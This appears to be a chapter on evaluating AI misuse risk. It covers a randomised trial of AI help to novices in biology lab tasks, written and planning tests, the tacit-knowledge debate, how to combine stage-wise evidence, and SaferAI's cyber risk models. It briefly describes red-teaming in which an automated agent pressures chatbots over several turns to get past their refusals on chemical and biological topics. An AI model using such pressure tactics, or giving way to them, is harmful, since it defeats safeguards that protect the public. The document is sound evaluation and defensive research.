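Evaluators could check parts of the network comparison against real intrusions, but they have no record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so every conclusion here is an extrapolation. The best evidence about hands-on work comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested whether AI models helped beginners carry out laboratory tasks and found no significant difference in the main outcome.

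A developer might cite that result to claim that the models gave these novices no uplift, that they would give none to novices in general, or that they would give none to a trained group. These claims need very different amounts of support.

### What the trial did and found

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

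Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The tasks modeled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but staff chose safe materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

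The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group managed this (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues report differences and ratios for the separate tasks, from which most of these percentages follow:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
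| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at it (P = 0.025). That is suggestive, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter cut-off of 0.005 for new causal claims.

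The finding of "no significant difference" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them. At the success rate observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

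After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimate that AI access would multiply success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The estimate for a new task is valid only if that task resembles these five, so we can't simply apply it to an untested stage.

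*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers who want to use a null result as evidence of safety run an equivalence test, which means deciding how large an effect would matter and then checking whether the data rule it out. The paper's example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. The interval for the core tasks has an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial is good evidence that these models did not make these novices five times as likely to succeed, but it can't rule out a doubling, if an effect of that size would matter.

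### Where the participants got stuck

A pass-or-fail outcome doesn't show partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and found that, for 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, more of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The exception was the last step of cloning. The AI group also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average.

Cloning explains why the AI group did better on individual tasks but not overall. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so cloning was the only other task that those who produced the virus had to complete. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them had also completed cloning. In the internet group, nine produced it and five of them had completed cloning. These numbers are too small to show that AI made people worse at cloning, but the AI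 group's advantage in virus production did not extend to cloning.

Multiplying the success rates for separate tasks can underestimate how many people complete all of them. If success at cloning and success at virus production had been unrelated, about 2.2% of the internet group would have been expected to complete both. The actual share was 6.6%, probably because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the other.

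Novices may have failed at cloning because they lacked practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and RAND (a research institute), tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before starting laboratory work on cloning, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

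In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, but Hong and colleagues counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces among others. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 did.

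The success rate for the practical work was therefore as high as 41%, not 21%. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had already gone wrong in the computer work. If all 60 had received correct advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the task. This estimate of what better advice alone might achieve is probably too optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

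Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. They also found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions badly, and novices tend to ask such questions. Their reanalysis assessed the models' advice but did not measure what people would do with it. In November 2026, they still described trials with more advanced models as future studies. The published laboratory evidence is therefore more than a year behind the models.

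### The stages the trial covers

The trial's tasks do not match OpenAI's five stages exactly. They overlap with acquisition and magnification because OpenAI's list has no separate stage for laboratory construction. The table keeps the published stage names.

| Stage | What the trial tested | Shared or in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pathway | Novices working alone with mid-2025 models | In doubt | Other people and newer models may behave differently |
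| Ideation | Nothing: staff set the objectives | In doubt | Only written tests cover it |
| Acquisition | Some laboratory skills, but not obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory | Mostly in doubt | Staff supplied nearly everything |
| Magnification | Growing cells and producing a harmless virus | Basic techniques are plausibly shared; the rest is in doubt | The same general skills, but safe and simplified tasks |
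| Formulation | Nothing | In doubt | Only written tests cover it |
| Release | Nothing | In doubt | Only written tests cover it |

The trial and the pathway overlap in a small but useful way. A person's intentions don't affect whether cells survive, so someone who can't keep them alive in the trial would have the same trouble elsewhere with the same cells and equipment. General biological knowledge supports this judgement without evidence from an attack.

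The trial is less informative about joining the steps. Staff supplied the starting materials for virus production, so participants did not have to rely on their own cloning work. A person could complete all three core tasks without carrying a product from one to the next. Hong and colleagues say that participants never integrated the steps into a complete workflow, and that cloning in particular was simpler than it would be in practice. Success in the trial is therefore weak evidence that someone could complete a real project.

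Novices' failure in the trial also does not rule out misuse, because the trial does not show that its tasks are bottlenecks for every biological attack. The tasks model one kind of laboratory project. An attacker who needed other skills, or found someone who already had these, would not face the same obstacles.

### Which way the differences push

For the stages the trial does touch, the table gives the effect of each difference on the success rate and on uplift separately.

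| Difference | In the trial | In a real attempt | Effect on the success rate | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly students, working alone | From complete beginners to trained teams | Too high for most beginners, too low for trained people | Unclear |
| Time | Up to 156 hours in eight weeks | Possibly much longer | Too low | Could be too high or too low |
| Materials | Equipped laboratory and stocked inventory | People must arrange these themselves | Too high | Too low if AI helps with this |
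| Supervision | Safety training and tests of finished samples; no technical advice | No staff to check the work, but other people may advise | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a completion bonus | Possibly more commitment, but also fear of discovery | Could go either way | Unclear |
| Model generation | Mid-2025 models without safety classifiers | Newer models, possibly with safeguards | Too low for better models, too high where safeguards work | The same |
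| Skill with AI | A four-hour course | Possibly months of practice | Too low for skilled users | Probably too low |

Extra time would help both groups, so its effect on uplift depends on what the AI does. If the AI only speeds people up, the internet group would eventually catch up and the difference would shrink. If it gets people past a step they would never manage without it, a longer trial would reveal more uplift. The cell culture results fit the first possibility fairly well, since the AI group finished sooner and most of the internet group also finished. For the harder tasks, too few people finished to tell which possibility applies.

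The level of supervision in the trial is hard to judge. Nobody taught the participants, and Active Site blocked email, messaging and other ways of asking for help. But participants could submit DNA for sequencing and get results within a day, and staff measured their finished samples. Someone working in secret might lack that feedback and carry a mistake forward without knowing it. An AI model might then help them more, because it could help them interpret what they saw, or hinder them more, because nobody would catch its errors.

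The participants may also not have used the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. These results suggest that more use would not necessarily have produced more uplift, but they do not show what a practised user could do.

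### One null result, three claims

The claim about these novices needs the least extrapolation. The trial supports it if the developer means that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase completion of the core tasks within eight weeks. It does not support a claim of "no uplift", because the combined estimate is positive, performance in cell culture improved, and the intervals include effects that a company might care about.

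To generalize from these participants to all novices, the developer has to show that the participants were typical. They were atypical in at least one respect, since their average score on a test of non-verbal reasoning was about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. Participants with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Half came from biological sciences and about a third from other sciences or engineering. An average member of the public would probably complete fewer tasks.

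That does not make the trial a safe upper limit on uplift. Less able beginners might gain little because they could not use the advice, or more because they had more to learn. Hong and colleagues looked for differences by reasoning ability, biology experience and previous AI use, and found none. But they could do this only for cell culture, and participants' biology experience varied too little to answer the question for people with real training.

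Even a perfect sample of novices would not settle the general claim, because the claim also covers other tasks and later models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about its particular combination of people, task, setting and AI system. The trial is therefore a useful starting point for estimating uplift among novices, but its null result can't be applied to 2026 models without further argument. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings make that argument harder to support, because they identify a stage where newer models probably give better help.

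The trial provides almost no support for the claim about a trained group. Trained people may ask better questions and already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. A group can also divide the work, which nobody in the trial could do.

Applying the trial's ratio of 1.42 to such a group would be a mistake, because it could overstate or understate the effect. The ratio implies an increase from 6.6% to about 9% for a novice, but from 60% to 85% for a trained group. For a group that already had an 80% chance, it would give an impossible figure of about 114%. The effect depends on the group's starting chance and the stage that holds it back, and the trial measured neither for such a group.

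In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors says the study directly addressed only one threat model, novices doing laboratory work. Trials with expert teams would be much harder, partly because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. The post calls for researchers to start testing designs now. It also leaves open whether trials like this one understate or overstate real effects. That is the right position, because it is unclear which way many of the differences above would shift the results.

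A large uplift in a future trial would not translate directly into an equal increase in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The increase in risk may be smaller because novices who gain laboratory skills would still face other stages, and because some of the existing risk comes from people who are not novices. The forecast is a judgement that no outbreak data can confirm.

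### Written and planning tests

Written tests give a very different impression from the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed novices with only the internet and, on some tests, experts. Across the study's benchmarks, AI access made novices about four times as accurate.

Zhang and colleagues studied two separate groups. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer computer-based tasks. Neither group did laboratory work, so the study measured knowledge and planning but did not test whether participants could act on what they learned.

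Novices' lack of manual skill in applying the models' biological knowledge does not fully explain the difference between the two studies. The notebooks show that cloning participants often failed at a computer task, the kind of task AI models were supposed to be good at. A written benchmark provides a clear question, whereas a laboratory participant has to realise what to ask and what information to include, so even the advice stage may differ between a written test and real use.

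OpenAI's 2024 study tested GPT-4, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Fifty biology experts and 50 students completed written tasks from the five stages, some using the model and others only the internet. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

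The OpenAI study and the laboratory trial both reached a null result, but they tested different stages. The OpenAI study evaluated written answers and did not test whether anyone could carry them out. Its experts gained more than its students, which is at least a reason not to assume that novices gain the most uplift.

Anthropic has run trials in which people draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In a 2025 trial, novices did somewhat better with its model, but even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes that would have led to failure. Its 2026 evidence on Claude Mythos Preview included a trial with PhD-level biologists, who averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

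The scores could support a decision to add safeguards, because trained people clearly produced better plans. This assumes that a better plan leads to more success in practice. The flaws in the plans could support a claim that the model had not yet made such people dangerous. But that claim assumes they could not notice and repair the mistakes while carrying out the plans, which is much less plausible for PhD-level biologists than for novices.

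A developer can use these tests without solving that problem if it makes only a narrow claim about planning. To claim that the whole threat remains out of reach, it needs separate evidence about the laboratory stages, and the trial with novices can't provide that evidence for experts. Benchmark questions don't provide it either. The METR post reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet o3 was among the models available to participants in the laboratory trial.

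*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests a cheaper way to keep up with new models. Researchers would fit an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, then reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. That could work for written tasks, where studies are quicker. Laboratory work has too few comparable trials to fit such an equation, and the one large trial shows that models with high benchmark scores can provide modest uplift.

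### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Written tests are often said to miss tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to put into words. If biological weapons work depends on it, AI advice may do little for a beginner. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that people use this term for skills of very different difficulty. The paper draws on their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience.

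They distinguish "weak" tacit knowledge, which an expert could write down but usually hasn't, from "somatic" knowledge, which is in the hands and senses, and "communal" knowledge, which belongs to a group whose members work together. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, and that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, the years of practice behind expert judgement are a real barrier, but defenders should not count on a lack of basic skills.

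The laboratory trial supports part of this. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone. The popularity of YouTube suggests that watching someone can replace some personal teaching. The low success rates in cloning and virus production show that competence at one basic skill isn't enough to complete a longer project, although some cloning failures came from bad advice rather than poor technique.

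Jia and colleagues also point to the large number of people who learn laboratory skills, including about 7,500 students a year who compete in iGEM, an international biological engineering competition. This is good evidence that beginners can learn, but weaker evidence that people working in secret can, because most students have teachers, equipment and classmates, and the numbers do not include everyone who tried and gave up.

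*Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book that Jia and colleagues cite as an example of the view they oppose, emphasises expertise and organisation. It argues that people must share what they know and keep working together, and that a weapons programme can fail at this even when it has money and scientific knowledge. The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had wealth, premises and members with scientific training, but failed in its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s. The Soviet Union did build biological weapons, with a state programme that employed many thousands of people over decades.

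Neither case establishes how much AI would help. Aum Shinrikyo's failure shows that resources and some education were not enough for that group, but we cannot separate the effect of lacking tacit knowledge from the effects of haste, secrecy or poor management. An AI model might have corrected some technical errors but left the organisation just as dysfunctional. The Soviet programme shows what a state needed to produce weapons reliably and in quantity. A small group attempting a single attack would not have to meet that standard, so the programme's size does not establish the minimum effort required.

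The two sides are partly discussing different stages and different attackers. Jia and colleagues argue reasonably that routine techniques are a poor barrier, while the historical argument is strongest where people must coordinate long projects and solve problems that no manual covers. The trial tested only routine techniques, with people who worked alone. To learn whether AI can make up for missing communal knowledge, researchers would have to give safe, connected tasks to teams, let them work for months, and withhold the outside checks from which the 2025 participants learned whether each sample had passed.

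## Joining the stages into a verdict

An evaluator who has judged each stage separately still has to reach a conclusion about the whole pathway. It is tempting to assume that if every finding is sound, the conclusion that combines them will be sound too. Reynolds rejects this assumption with what he calls a non-composition principle:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, and "Warr" means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its purpose. C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference, from the start of C₁ to the end of C₂. The formula means that good enough evidence for each inference doesn't guarantee good enough evidence for the combination.

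Reynolds gives a hypothetical example from a law firm. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In another, lawyers who review a research tool's drafts catch 99% of the made-up citations. Both findings may be right, but suppose the tool also leaves out an important case in 20% of its drafts and the lawyers don't notice. A fifth of the finished memos are then defective, and multiplying the two percentages would not reveal this because neither study measured omissions.

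### Whether two stages meet

Reynolds starts by checking whether the first inference ends where the second begins. He compares the two points using the five fields the evaluator has already recorded for each stage.

Suppose volunteers with an AI system take control of an employee's computer in 60% of attempts on a simulated network. Investigators' records show that intruders who controlled such a computer went on to steal customer records in 50% of cases. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of theft, but the findings don't meet:

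| Field | Where the first finding ends | Where the second finding begins |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A volunteer with the AI system | An experienced intruder, usually without AI |
| Population | Computers that the evaluators built | Computers at companies that discovered a break-in |
| Conditions | Nobody watching | Security staff may be watching |
| Outcome | Control at any moment | Control that lasted at least an hour |
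| Period | One week before release | The previous three years |

Findings can still be useful despite a mismatch, but the evaluator needs either separate evidence that the difference is harmless or a way to correct for it. To correct for the difference in outcome, the evaluator could return to the logs and count only the takeovers that lasted an hour. If the figure falls from 60% to 40%, the evaluator should use 40% in the next step. The difference in people is harder to address, because the evaluator can't tell from the logs what an experienced intruder would have done.

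Even when all five fields match, the combined figure can be wrong. If theft requires a takeover, the chance that an intruder with the system steals the records is:

P(theft | AI) = P(takeover | AI) × P(theft | takeover, AI)

The test supplies the first term. The records supply only P(theft | takeover), which doesn't account for the AI system. The evaluator can use this as the second term if the system's help makes no further difference to the chance of theft once the intruder has control. This condition would fail if, for example, the system took over computers by methods that alerted the security staff.

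The evaluator should also check whether the findings depend on the same evidence. If the takeover and theft figures come from the same simulated network, a flaw in it could distort both.

Some findings are relevant to the same question without forming a chain. Reynolds distinguishes composition, where one result is an input to the next, from convergence, where separate results support the same claim, and replacement, where direct evidence makes the earlier result unnecessary. In the network comparison, the real espionage campaign replaced the simulated network as evidence about breaking into a network from outside. The campaign did not confirm the model's score on the simulation, and an evaluator who cited both as steps in one argument would overstate the case.

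### A path measured one link at a time

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide chatbot misuse into three links. "Know" is the dangerous knowledge a model discloses, "Bypass" is getting past its refusals, and "Act" is producing content someone could use. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological subjects, with a separate procedure for each link.

Multiple-choice questions measured knowledge, the first link. For the second, an automated agent pressured the model over several turns of conversation. For the third, the models received a different set of open-ended queries, and when a model complied, its answer was scored on how usable it was.

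The models' results differed between links. Models with similar knowledge varied widely in how well they resisted pressure, and the most resistant models gave answers that were no less usable when they did comply. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge increased in every model family, but the trend in resistance varied by family. A regulator who looked at only one link could therefore rank the models badly.

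The three results still don't give the probability of getting through the path, because the second link ends with a model that has given in after a long conversation, while the third begins with a fresh query. A model's answers might be vaguer or more detailed after a long argument than after a simple request.

Jin and colleagues have a good reason for using separate queries. If a model complies in only two conversations out of a hundred, an evaluator has just two answers to score, and they may be unusual. An evaluator could keep the separate queries and also score those few answers to see whether they look similar to the answers to the separate queries. That would provide at least weak evidence for a bridge.

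The differing units are another obstacle to combining the results. Knowledge is measured on a statistical ability scale, resistance and usability are rubric scores, and the non-compliance rate is a proportion. Jin and colleagues therefore report a profile rather than a single number. They do pair the non-compliance rate with the usability of the answers, which is reasonable because both come from the same queries.

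The scores also cannot serve as probabilities. On a 100-point scale, the AI judge's scores averaged 23.8 points higher than those of three human experts for resistance and 18.4 points higher for usability. Overrating resistance makes models look safer, while overrating usability makes them look more dangerous, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models.

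The name of the last link, "Act", could also mislead a reader, because it ends with text on a screen and the study excludes physical work and real-world harm. Anyone combining these results with the laboratory trial with novices would need to show that participants would receive similar text and could use it.

The most alarming result from any one stage is a poor verdict on a whole pathway, because an attacker has to get through every stage and that result may come from the easiest. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model testing in roughly this way, taking the highest level of danger that any test detects as a lower bound on what the system can do. This makes sense if the tests form a single scale from mild to severe, but the stages of a pathway don't.

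### Four stages and one wrong assumption

When each stage starts where the previous one ended, the evaluator can multiply the stages' success rates. In this invented example, an intruder with an AI system has to take over an employee's computer, reach the machine that holds the customer records, stay unnoticed and copy the records out. The evaluator has treated the first two stages as common to the evaluation task and the real attack, and has used evidence from real companies to correct the success rates for the other two.

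| | Take over | Reach records | Stay unnoticed | Copy out | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Over 0.99 |
| Last two stages corrected | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| First stage also corrected | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Correcting the last two stages reduces the chance of success to a quarter of the test figure. The third row covers the case where the first stage was never really shared, perhaps because real companies update their software more often than the evaluators did. The true chance is then a third of the corrected figure, even though the evaluators handled both stages in doubt properly.

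The danger of that mistake depends on the claim. An evaluator arguing that the system can carry out the theft has overstated the case, while one arguing that it can't has been too cautious. The second error is safer, but it could lead a company to withhold a useful system unnecessarily. If the company's limit is a 5% chance per attempt, the system fails at 0.11 and passes at 0.04, so the verdict depends on the unchecked stage.

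Repeated attempts matter here too, because a system that meets the limit for one attempt could still be a serious problem. The last column of the table uses this formula:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance of success on each attempt and n is the number of attempts. A verdict that gives p without discussing n is incomplete.

Uncertainty about single stages also grows when the stages are combined. Suppose the chance of staying unnoticed is estimated at between 0.2 and 0.5, and the chance of copying the records out at between 0.3 and 0.6. If the first two stages have chances of 0.9 and 0.8, the chance of success per attempt ranges from 0.04 to 0.22, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts ranges from 0.36 to 0.91. The evaluator should report that range, because a single figure from the middle would suggest more certainty than the evidence supports.

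### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the average success rate at each stage can be badly wrong even if every average is correct. Suppose half of all companies are easy targets, where an intruder has a 0.9 chance at each of four stages, and half are hard, with a 0.1 chance at each. Every stage then averages 0.5, and the product is:

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

But an intruder gets through all four stages at 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 of the easy companies and almost none of the hard ones. The true average success rate is 0.33, more than five times the product of the stage averages.

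The error comes from testing each stage on all the companies. In a real attack, the intruders who reach the second stage are mostly inside easy companies, so their chance there is 0.82, not 0.5. It rises to 0.89 at the third stage and 0.90 at the fourth. Multiplying these conditional figures gives the right answer:

0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 0.33

An evaluator who restarts the AI system at each stage tends to measure 0.5 four times. To get the conditional figures, the evaluator has to let the system continue from the point it reached, or at least record at each stage which targets it succeeded against.

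Multiplying the stage averages can also overstate the chance of success. Suppose half of the intruders work fast and noisily, with a 0.9 chance of getting in and a 0.1 chance of staying unnoticed, while the other half work slowly, with those chances reversed. Both stages average 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but every intruder has only a 0.09 chance of doing both.

The difference between easy and hard targets also affects repeated attempts. With a 0.33 chance of success per attempt, an intruder who attacks ten companies chosen at random has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, because the attempts are independent. An intruder who attacks the same company ten times has only about a 50% chance, because a hard company remains hard. An intruder who can recognise an easy company in advance has a 66% chance on the first attempt.

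Published averages often lack the information needed to detect this. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the average score moved by a median of 0.0068 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change on individual questions had a median of 0.0678, about ten times as large, because some answers improved while others got worse. A test report that gives only a success rate for each stage can hide a similar split between targets, so evaluators should keep the results for each target.

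### Bypasses and attackers who adapt

The four-stage product covers only one route. In the last row of the table, the takeover is the hardest stage, with a 0.3 chance of success. An intruder who buys stolen login details can skip it, and the chance of success per attempt rises from 0.04 to:

0.8 × 0.35 × 0.45 ≈ 0.13

This is higher than the figure the evaluator had before discovering the mistake about the first stage. Correcting that stage made the calculation more accurate for intruders who have to break in but less accurate for those who don't. For each route, the evaluator needs a separate calculation and an estimate of how many attackers could use it.

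A single stage can also have alternative routes. Suppose one method of getting in has a 0.3 chance of working and another has a 0.4 chance. An intruder who can try both has a 0.58 chance of getting in if the results are independent. If trying one rules out the other, the chance can't exceed 0.4 unless the intruder can tell which method suits which company.

A failed attempt can also change the odds of later ones. If it puts the company on alert, later attempts are less likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.11 and halves after every failure. Ten attempts then give a 21% chance of at least one success, compared with 70% if the attempts are independent. If the intruder instead learns from each failure, the chance could be higher than 70%.

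Defences lead to similar problems. Suppose the company in the second row of the table improves its monitoring, and an intruder's chance of staying unnoticed falls from 0.35 to 0.1. The overall chance drops from 0.11 to 0.03. Intruders then learn to work more slowly, which raises the chance of staying unnoticed to 0.25 and the overall chance to 0.08. The better monitoring still helps, but much less than it did before intruders adapted.

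Evaluators can't list every way an attacker might respond, but they can ask what a sensible attacker would do about the stage that lowers the product most. If the answer is easy and obvious, the verdict should not depend on that stage.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on such pathways comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected damage in a year:

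Damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divided the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives. They first used incident data, case studies and a specialist's review to estimate how often attackers succeed at each step without useful help from AI.

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), explains why the figure without AI matters. The models might reveal a step where people very rarely succeed without AI. If AI raised the chance of success at that step from 0.05 to 0.5, the chance of completing the attack would be ten times as high. Raising another step from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the chance of completing the attack by only an eighth.

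Murray and colleagues then linked the steps to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The researchers ordered the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain point. The experts then estimated the attackers' chance of succeeding at each step, given that they had succeeded at the previous one.

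That question avoids the mistake with easy and hard targets, provided the experts take it literally. In that example, the correct answer for the second stage is 0.82, but an expert who pictured a typical company would say 0.5.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The experts stated a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. The model required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

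A computer simulation combined the experts' estimates by drawing values from their ranges many times. Each draw used only one expert's values, so an expert's pessimism about every step carried through to the result. This avoided one false assumption, that an expert's estimates for different steps are independent. Mixing experts across steps would have made their disagreements partly cancel out.

In seven of the nine models, AI systems from around October 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. In some models AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it improved their chances of success or made attacks more damaging.

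Expected damage fell in the other two models, which cover espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages, so part of the apparent benefit to defenders came from the estimation method.

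The comparison with human experts gives another reason for caution. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, the result would be less than 3% of the correct figure:

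0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten, but nobody knows which group was more accurate.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses. Their models treat each step as a complete success or failure, follow one main route, and leave out defenders' responses to AI. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the experts' judgement is the bridge, in Reynolds's terms, from a benchmark score to a convincing phishing email. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

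### Objections to the numbers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Several co-authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so some of this is self-criticism.

They say most current models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption that is "rarely justified". A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. SaferAI's questions about consecutive steps cover only some of these relationships.

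Checking the models against past attacks is also difficult, because sources disagree about how much damage the attacks caused. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers without AI become rarer, researchers may have to measure uplift in experiments with volunteers, which would again raise the question of whether the volunteers resemble attackers.

An alternative approach includes defences in the model and represents how the causes of an attack affect one another, so it could capture the monitoring in the earlier example. But the standard version can't represent loops in which defenders and attackers respond to each other. The number of probabilities that experts must supply can also grow exponentially.

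The main argument for publishing such numbers is that they let experts see exactly where they disagree. It is a good one, because two people who both call a risk "moderate" may have very different attacks in mind. Experts can also use the numbers to find which step most affects the result. The numbers are much less suitable for deciding whether a system is below a legal limit, since the answer may depend on a few guesses that no one has been able to check. Even ranking attacks requires care if the method can make AI appear to reduce a risk.

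### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer should begin by changing the values for the stages that the evaluator treated as shared. In the four-stage example, lowering the first stage from 0.9 to 0.3 moves the system across the company's limit, so the evidence for that stage deserves more attention than the evidence for a stage where the same change would not affect the verdict.

Reynolds lists 11 questions for checking how inferences join. The table includes some of them, adapted to misuse pathways, and others that follow from the methods and examples above.

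| Question | Common error | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the claim that the evaluator set out to test? | Broadening the claim, or narrowing it until it passes | The conclusion covers more attackers than the test did, or excludes exactly the cases that failed |
| Does each stage begin where the last one ended? | Joining findings that share only a name | "Access" means a password in one row and control of a computer in the next |
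| Why does each shared stage count as shared? | Simple induction | The reason is blank or says that nobody knows of a difference |
| Did the system continue from its own earlier work? | Multiplying averages from separate tests | Every stage started afresh, and the report gives no results for individual targets |
| Do several findings depend on the same source? | Counting one piece of evidence more than once | The same network, expert or AI judge appears in most rows |
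| What would an attacker do if this stage were blocked? | Missing a bypass | The diagram has one route, or the evaluator calls a stage a bottleneck only because it is expensive |
| How many attempts could an attacker make, and against whom? | Treating the chance per attempt as the whole risk | The verdict gives a percentage but no number of attempts |
| What happened to the uncertainty about each stage? | Dropping it from the final figure | The stages have ranges, but the verdict is a single number |
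| Would the conclusion stand if the test had never taken place? | Presenting replacement as confirmation | All the support comes from real incidents, but the report says they validate the test |
| What finding would overturn the verdict? | Making a claim that no evidence could count against | The evaluator treats success as proof of danger and failure as proof of hidden ability |
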